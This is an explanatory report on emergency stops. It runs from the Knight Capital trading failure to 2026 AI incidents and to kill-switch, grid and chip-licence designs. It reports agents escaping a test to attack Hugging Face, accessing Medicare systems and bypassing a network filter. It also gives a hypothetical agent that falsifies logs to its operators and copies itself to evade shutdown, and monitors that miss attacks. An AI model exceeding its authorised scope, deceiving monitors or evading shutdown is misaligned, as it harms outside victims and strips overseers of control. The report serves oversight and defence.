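Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it planned to start using new software in its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains what went wrong.

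Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of its router, in 2003 but left the code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled an order, and they didn't retest the function. The new software reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on. In late July 2012 a technician installing this software missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

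On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. This left Knight with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million.

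The first warnings were 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which an internal system sent to Knight staff from about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within about a second. However, Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and its main monitoring tool did not display it.

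Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team spent most of the 45 minutes searching for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Because those servers still contained the old code and incoming orders still carried the signal, they began running Power Peg as well.

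Undoing the latest change is a sensible first step when a fault does no harm while engineers investigate, but in an emergency it is risky because the diagnosis may be wrong. Disconnecting the whole router would have ended the unwanted trading whatever the cause, though it would also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders. Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect it, and one of the firm's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded limits on profit and loss.

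The SEC (2013) announced in October that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, limited its financial exposure and responded to incidents. The SEC criticised Knight for learning too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

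### Trading kill switches today

The market access rule, which Knight broke, came into force in 2011 and still applies. Brokers must set capital and credit limits in advance and automatically block orders that would exceed them. They must also block orders that appear erroneous or duplicated. They must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule leaves the exact design of a stop to each broker. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls that include the ability to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

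European Union rules are more specific. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every trading venue. Compliance staff must always have access to this control or be able to contact someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. A trading system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

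Cancelling outstanding orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router could have sent new ones a moment later and cancellation does not reverse completed trades. The limit on repeated executions suits the fault better, because Power Peg kept filling the same orders. The limit also prevents an automatic restart.

Exchanges can intervene from outside the firm. US exchanges offer their members kill switches that cancel existing orders and block new ones. They also pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes. These price limits protect other investors but do not detect faulty routers well. Of Knight's 154 stocks, the SEC identified only 37 in which the firm did most of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

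Automatic stops are also easy to apply to trading, because every order passes through a few known gateways and the money at risk is a single number that a computer can compare with a limit thousands of times a second. There is no comparable number for the harm an AI agent is doing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI models could find and exploit security flaws. The test was supposed to run in isolation, and OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards so that they would not lower the score. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents taking the test attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours.

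OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the press coverage give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Discovery or decision |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices that models under test have reached the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
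| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work using the research models involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it |
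| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, which staff had overlooked |

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own servers before learning where it came from. It could not stop the agents themselves, and OpenAI, which could, did not yet know that they were responsible. OpenAI worked this out a week after the attack ended, four days after the incident became public.

The discovery was also partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators linked the two the next day, when the companies compared their evidence. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026), but the technical report published five weeks later shows that the discovery was indirect.

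OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities to respond, as Sabin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. It could have paused the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. That might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have restarted the test without finding every weakness. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

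OpenAI stopped the test quickly once it knew of the problem, but finding every copy of the models took longer. The last checkpoint was found ten days after the alert and six days after staff had reported that everything was off. Any company that wants to shut down a model quickly therefore needs a current list of where its copies are running, and someone has to check that list against the machines.

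OpenAI then encrypted the main research model and restricted access to it. It tightened the isolation of its research computers, at first blocking outbound network access for all jobs on them, and now restores the affected models only case by case. It also adopted its half-hour rule for suspicious activity after the incident, and later paused some of its training.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, which he calls another experiment that escaped the lab, and why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the same law. One difference is intent. Morris deliberately released his worm onto other people's machines, although he did not mean to crash them. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. OpenAI intended its agents to attack test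 targets, and nothing in its account suggests that it wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems. Congress has since amended the law, but the provision on damage still requires either intentional access or intentional damage.

### Incidents that took weeks or months to emerge

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, at least 44 days later. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after its discovery.

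After so long, an emergency stop could do little about the original access. The useful steps were to find out what had happened and warn the people responsible for the affected systems. The government could not start its own response until it received the report. A deadline for telling the victim might have shortened this last delay, but a deadline for stopping an agent would not have.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its tests had affected outside organisations because of setup errors. The earliest dated from April, so detection took at most three to four months. It may have taken less, since a company may spend weeks investigating before it publishes anything. A misconfigured test can be particularly hard to catch because staff who expect to see a model attacking a simulated target may notice nothing unusual when the target is real.

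### What case reports leave out

People investigate emergency stops that fail or come too late and publish reports on them, but an operator who notices a faulty job after two minutes and cancels it has little reason to write one. The published cases are therefore almost no help in estimating how often stops fail. Six reported failures could come from 12 emergencies or from 6,000, so the failure rate could be one in two or one in a thousand. The PARC researchers did report a stop that worked, but they were mainly writing about distributed computing.

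The missing cases also distort the average delay. Leaving out quick, successful stops makes people look slower than they usually are. Undiscovered incidents are missing too, and because they have the longest delays, their absence lowers the average. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. Knight's 97 emails look decisive to someone who knows what happened at 9:30. To judge whether staff should have halted the router because of them, one would need to know how many similar messages arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June raises the same question about how often similar alerts were harmless.

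The companies involved often control what outsiders can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the shutdown after 19 July. The warnings and the shutdown matter most for judging how well OpenAI could stop its own agents, but the main account of them is the company's own.

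Evidence can also disappear. Investigators of the Morris worm found that sites routinely discarded old logs, and MIT's chronology was not enough to establish whether the worm had started at Cornell or MIT. The Second Circuit later stated that the worm was released at MIT.

### The cases compared

The times below are approximate, and they measure different things because each account records different events.

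| Case | Time until someone noticed | Time from noticing to stopping | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARC worm | Up to one night | Not recorded, but one command stopped every segment | Researchers with the control program |
| Morris worm | 5 hours | 24 hours until repairs covered both software flaws; disruption lasted days | Staff at each site, for their own machines |
| Knight Capital | Almost immediate, after 97 unread emails | 45 minutes | Knight's staff |
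| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face: at most 5 days; OpenAI: 9 days to link it to its agents | The test: about a day after the 19 July alert; the last checkpoint: 10 days | Hugging Face on its own servers; OpenAI for the agents |
| Access to Medicare systems | At least 44 days | Discovered too late for a stop to help | The agent's operator |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | At most 4 months | No figure | Anthropic |

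## Shutting down an AI system that runs in data centres

In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to shut down every copy of the models connected with the attack on Hugging Face, although they were its own research models. Stopping an AI system that someone else is running would be harder. Such a system depends on accounts, software, network links, chips and electricity, and cutting off one of these may stop it. Companies routinely use the narrowest of these controls. There is no public record of a government using the broadest ones against an AI, so the case for them rests on policy analysis and a few tabletop exercises.

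### Training runs, services and copies

A training run is the easiest AI workload to shut down. Thousands of chips work on one job and exchange results after every small adjustment to the weights, so stopping a few of them normally stalls the whole run. The developer knows where the chips are and loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

A model in public use runs as many separate copies. Serving a model takes much less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. The developer can still stop every copy it serves if it has an accurate list of them.

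The developer cannot shut down copies that other people hold. A customer may have licensed the weights, a thief may have stolen them, or the developer may have published them. An AI agent might also find computers to run on by itself. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. He describes how an AI could contact a cloud provider and move to hardware its developer does not control, where the people paying the bill may not know it is there.

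A halt leaves the saved weights intact. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about 13 minutes. To restart the model, somebody only has to load the file onto suitable chips. Because the halt is reversible, a false alarm interrupts service for some hours but doesn't destroy the model, which is a reason to stop early when in doubt.

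A model that has been shut down can be restarted from any copy of its weights. Deleting every copy would prevent this, but it would also destroy evidence, and the company might miss one. Encrypting the weights is less drastic, and OpenAI did this with its main research model after the July attack. A company could split the key among five people so that any three of them could unlock the weights together. No single employee could then restart the model under pressure from a customer or a manager.

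### The points at which people can intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues classify kill switches by the level of technology they act on, from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has an *intervention owner*, the organisation with technical control over the switch, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses as a six-rung ladder. Monitoring is rung 1, and disconnecting the electricity grid is rung 6 because it is the least precise and most costly option. The table below combines the two schemes and adds single sessions and chips, which are not separate rungs on the ladder.

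| Where to intervene | Who holds the switch | What else it disrupts | Why it may fail | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session or agent | The company running the agent | One user's task | Other sessions keep running | Commercial products offer it |
| Credentials (rung 2) | Developer or cloud provider | Other programs that share the account | The agent has credentials nobody knows about | Routine in computer security |
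| Model service (rung 3) | Developer | Every user of the model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | OpenAI stopped its research models in July 2026 |
| Network link (rung 2 if voluntary, rung 5 if compelled) | Developer or cloud provider; network companies if compelled | Other traffic on the link | One missed connection may be enough | Companies disconnect their own machines; compelled disconnection is largely untested |
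| Chip | Data centre operator | Other work on that chip | The model can run on another chip | Routine for faulty chips |
| Building (rung 4) | Data centre operator | Every customer in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | No public case involving an escaped AI |
| Grid (rung 6) | Utility, grid operator or government | Possibly neighbours on the same supply | Backup power, or computers abroad | Accidental power failures only |

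Monitoring can't stop a system by itself, but people rarely use a shutdown switch until they are alerted to a problem. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. The research organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

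After an alert, responders have to work out which switch to use. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A company can look up beforehand who controls each switch and what their telephone number is. Finding the origin is harder to prepare for. OpenAI, for example, took a week to connect its agents to the attack.

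### Sessions and credentials

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that claim can apply only to credentials the product controls.

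Blocking an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately. Many online services accept a temporary pass after checking only its signature and expiry date. If a pass lasts an hour and the agent obtained it ten minutes before an administrator closed the account, the agent may keep its access for another 50 minutes. Passes that last five minutes would shorten this delay but would need to be renewed more often.

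Colgan and colleagues report that agents in tests have acquired and used accounts, passes and other credentials that their operators did not know about. Administrators can't cancel credentials they don't know exist, so the safest order is to stop the agent's program first, if staff can reach it, and then search the logs of other services for accounts it created.

### Model services and network links

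A developer that withdraws a model cuts off everyone who depends on it, including users who have nothing to do with the incident, such as a water company that might be using the same model as a criminal. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people are learning to protect against the risks. The developer could reduce the damage by switching customers to an older model, if that model is safe and works with their software. OpenAI's shutdown in July did not test this, because it involved research models, not a service that utilities depended on.

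A narrower response may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's internet address, restricting access to the model or blocking the harness that connects the model to its tools. Blocking the address may only delay the criminal, because an address is easy to change.

Cutting a network link isolates a program without stopping it. This helps when the harm travels over the network, but not when the program controls machinery inside the same building. Staff who manage the servers remotely may lock themselves out when they cut the link, so they need a separate management connection or someone on site.

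A developer or cloud provider can disconnect its own machines. If it refuses, authorities have to approach the companies that carry its traffic, the exchanges where networks meet and the operator of the building. Colgan and colleagues warn that missing a single connection could make the effort fail, and that the available legal powers are unsuited to the purpose, untested or both.

### Chips and buildings

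Disconnecting a single chip is precise only if operators know which chip is running the program, and even then the scheduling software may move the work elsewhere. Switching off the building requires less diagnosis, but in a *colocation* centre, where many companies rent space for their own servers, it also shuts down the other tenants' machines.

An abrupt stop can also strain the electrical equipment. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as Boston, and half of that demand can vanish and return every few seconds, according to an energy executive quoted in Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*. The demand swings because the chips in a training run all speed up and slow down together. These swings have already cracked turbines and broken the cranks of gas engines at some sites.

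Halting such a site at full load would remove twice as much demand as one of these swings, and the demand would not come back. Power stations would have to reduce their output quickly to match. If it is safe to wait a few minutes, the operator can stop the computers in groups, much as Shoch and Hupp staggered the reloading of their machines at Xerox PARC. Grid companies would need to know in advance about any plan for an emergency shutdown of this size.

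### Why cutting the electricity may not work

Colgan and colleagues examine when a government might want to cut the electricity and whether it could. They consider a hypothetical, moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware, and set aside catastrophes so severe that officials would ignore legal obstacles.

In this case, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented space at a colocation centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates credentials that nobody has listed. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version or the servers.

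Officials would consider cutting the power only if earlier responses had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four possible reasons for such a failure: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have compromised the systems used to stop it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause several of these problems at once by deceiving staff, threatening them or falsifying their instrument readings. All four could therefore coincide more often than the one case in 10,000 expected if each had an independent 10% chance of occurring. The same kind of common-cause failure limits the value of a second valve in a refinery.

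Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough today. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback. The researchers identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the AI's physical location, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty about who may act.

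Backup power is the main engineering obstacle to shutting down a data centre. When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly and keep the computers running while diesel generators start. In July 2024, a power-line fault in northern Virginia led dozens of data centres to switch to backup power within about a minute and a half. Demand on the grid fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts, but the data centres kept running. Although nobody was trying to shut them down, the incident shows that disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not necessarily stop its computers.

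If a site has two days of backup fuel, cutting its grid connection could take two days to shut it down, or longer if a supplier delivers more fuel. Some AI data centres also generate their own electricity from gas and may hardly need the grid. To stop the computers quickly, someone has to enter the building and disconnect the backup supply too. That requires the operator's cooperation or the power to override the operator, and cutting the grid was supposed to avoid the need for either.

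Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis of power cuts to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. An agent that can copy itself to new computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order would survive the loss of any one building.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Another proposal is to build the switch into the chips. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. The licence might be a short message with an expiry date and the issuer's digital signature. The chip would check the signature with a key stored inside it, and would stop working after the expiry date unless it received a new licence. Authorities could stop the chip by withholding the next licence, without sending a command or entering the building.

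This design is fail-safe, but the length of the licence determines how quickly it stops a chip. Suppose licences last 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month. If the issuer then refused all renewals, half the chips would still be running after 15 days and the last would stop after 30. That would be too slow for most emergencies, though it might help to enforce a long-term agreement.

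In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a much faster version suggested by Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. A chip would stop almost as soon as they withheld the message, but all the chips would stop if the licensing service broke down for more than a minute. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. The issuer would need several independent servers, and hospitals and utilities might need licences that last longer than a minute.

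The issuer would also have to know which chips the dangerous system was using. Otherwise it would have to stop a whole data centre, or every licensed chip in a country. Chips without the mechanism would keep working, so an agent could move to older hardware.

Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks engineers would have to make them much more resistant to tampering, Axios reports. A thief can study a licensed chip in a laboratory for months, whereas an online service can at least detect and block an attacker. CNAS also wants countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate so that all such chips include the mechanism. Redesigning the chips without slowing them down could take years, according to The Indian Express (2026).

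### The switch as a target

A remote switch gives attackers a new target. The Indian Express reports concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch, a fear people have also had about similar mechanisms in smartphones. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents an extreme version of this objection. A faulty switch could also do great damage without an attacker. In 2024 a defective update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. A mistaken stop order to every AI chip could cause similarly widespread disruption.

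If a shutdown mechanism can only stop a chip, an attacker who takes control of it can cause an outage but cannot read the model's weights or give the AI instructions. A mechanism that also grants general access to the servers would be far more dangerous, so engineers should keep the shutdown mechanism separate from the tools that administrators use to install software.

Designers could require signatures from several organisations before a stop order takes effect. An attacker would then have to steal more than one key, but a real emergency stop would take longer, and one unreachable organisation might block it. With licensed chips, an attacker can cause an outage just by blocking the renewal messages, but would have to forge them to keep a dangerous system running. Longer licences protect against blocked messages but also delay a genuine stop.

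A switch inside the building, with no network connection, avoids these remote attacks. Somebody has to be there to use it, which is easy at a staffed data centre but hard across hundreds of small sites. These trade-offs weaken the case for a universal remote switch more than for a local one. A data centre operator can already turn off the building, so a well-marked local control adds little that a hacker could exploit.

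### What a coordinated halt would require

An emergency stop applies to a particular system, but some researchers also want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what this would take. It distinguishes restrictions on training, on inference, and on *post-training*, the further adjustment of a model after its main training run. A ban on new training does not stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists.

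Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures by technical readiness. They rate 15 as "high", meaning that no technological obstacle remains; 12 as "medium", meaning that the measure needs significant work; and eight as "low", meaning that no working prototype exists. The table lists some of the measures that matter most for a shutdown.

| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
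| Restricting chips at the data centre, for example with kill switches | High |
| Verifiably shutting down chip factories | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Tracking or restricting chips through features built into them | Low |
| Restricting consumer computers | Low |
| Making models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

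The grades cover only the technology. Engineers know how to close a chip factory, but its owners or government might not agree to it. Barnett and colleagues call the grades preliminary best estimates. They appear less optimistic than CNAS about hardware controls, because their "low" grade conflicts with the claim that versions of licensed chips already exist. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since a licensing feature can exist without being able to withstand a determined government.

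Researchers have compared five plans for a halt. One would stop the production of new advanced chips. Rival countries could check compliance fairly easily because only a few dozen factories make these chips. Existing chips would still work, so this plan would slow future development but would not stop a dangerous model that was already running. Another plan is based on the assumption that governments will act only after a serious emergency. They would then begin monitoring computing power worldwide.

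All five plans need substantial control over AI chips, through tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacture. Most also depend on some measures with low readiness. Barnett and colleagues therefore recommend starting to track chips soon, because tracking becomes harder as more chips leave the factories. They acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand international authority over AI and delay some of its benefits.

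They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres in an emergency, but finding a rogue AI that has spread to personal computers could be effectively impossible. To limit its spread, they suggest that cloud providers, banks and online employment services verify their customers' identities. They also recommend fail-safe mechanisms in power grids, stock markets and supply chains, which would help even if no one could find the AI.

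### RAND's exercises and studies

In July 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study by Somani and colleagues of how prepared governments and companies were for losing control of an AI system. They found that detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and nobody may be watching the modified copies of a model whose weights are public. Ordinary firewalls and malware detectors are essential but may not be enough, particularly if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

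Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse their procedures for raising an alarm. They want governments to track computing resources, consider making incident reports compulsory, and protect employees who report dangers. OpenAI's handling of the alert of 27 June 2026 supports the advice to rehearse.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour crisis games that RAND began running in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president on a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles by taking over vehicles, robots and infrastructure. At first they did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned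 that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants' plans depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought they couldn't do both, so they looked for actions that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

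The participants also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without stopping everything else, and doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use, where they were and whom to contact at the companies, some of them foreign, that made or operated them. Some argued that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because an attacker might control the software. In two of the exercises, participants also discussed the security and civil-rights risks of putting such switches in many products.

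Smith and colleagues tested participants' judgement and planning but did not shut down a real machine. Their scenario assumed that the AI had already spread widely, which partly explains the participants' pessimism about stopping it. The more informative finding is that experienced officials could not choose a response until they knew who was attacking.

### Drastic measures against a global rogue AI

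*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. For each of three options, Vermeer reviewed the technical literature, without running experiments, and asked which assumptions would have to be true for the option to work.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and damage the electronics connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better protected targets. One explosion produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would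 take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war. The pulses could also ruin the power supplies and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and the AI could meanwhile restore itself from backups.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to do. One method is to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but this would require control over most of the world's largest network companies. Another is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Nine of the servers' 12 operators are based in the United States. Many other machines keep copies of the records, so the internet would fail gradually, with most lookups failing after about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses could keep communicating.

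Physically cutting connections would be slower still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it occupied. People would have to do that without the internet, a difficulty some sites faced during the Morris worm outbreak.

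Vermeer also discusses two kinds of specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer" programs would look for the AI and delete it. In the 1970s, a program called Reaper deleted another called Creeper in a similar way, but Creeper did not resist deletion. The tools Vermeer describes are speculative, and the defenders might lose control of them too.

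Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread around the world, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, so his study is not evidence that those would fail. In September 2026 he told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and could have been enough for the incidents so far. He was less confident that a company would use one, because shutting down a system costs money and may put the company behind its competitors.

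## Who can order an AI system to be stopped

In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world. Officials issued the order under a law meant for controlling exports, and it appears to have been the first to take a leading model offline everywhere. In 2023, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT only from Italy, for about four weeks, after the country's data-protection authority acted against the company.

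### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it. The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane.

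Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to export the models or give any foreign national access to them, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the models that night and kept its other models online.

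Lawyers call this kind of order an *is-informed letter*. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

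The legal basis was new, because the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, according to the law firm note Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

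A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. These are the company's own tests, and the government did not publish its evidence when it acted.

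More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what would justify lifting the order, and who would decide.

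Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The German broadcaster DW reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

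A government can thus stop a cooperative company's service within hours. The June order does not show what would happen if a company refused or an AI resisted. It also caused a much wider outage than Lutnick had demanded, because Anthropic had no control for cutting off only foreign users. Officials can get a narrower shutdown only if the company has already built a control for it.

### When developers stopped their own systems

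No official ordered the other large halts of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra wherever that work did not meet new security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

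OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a network filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The pause did not cover less capable models, or inference without tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

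Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a narrower halt. The company stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. In November it postponed its next model's main training run to January but let smaller research runs continue.

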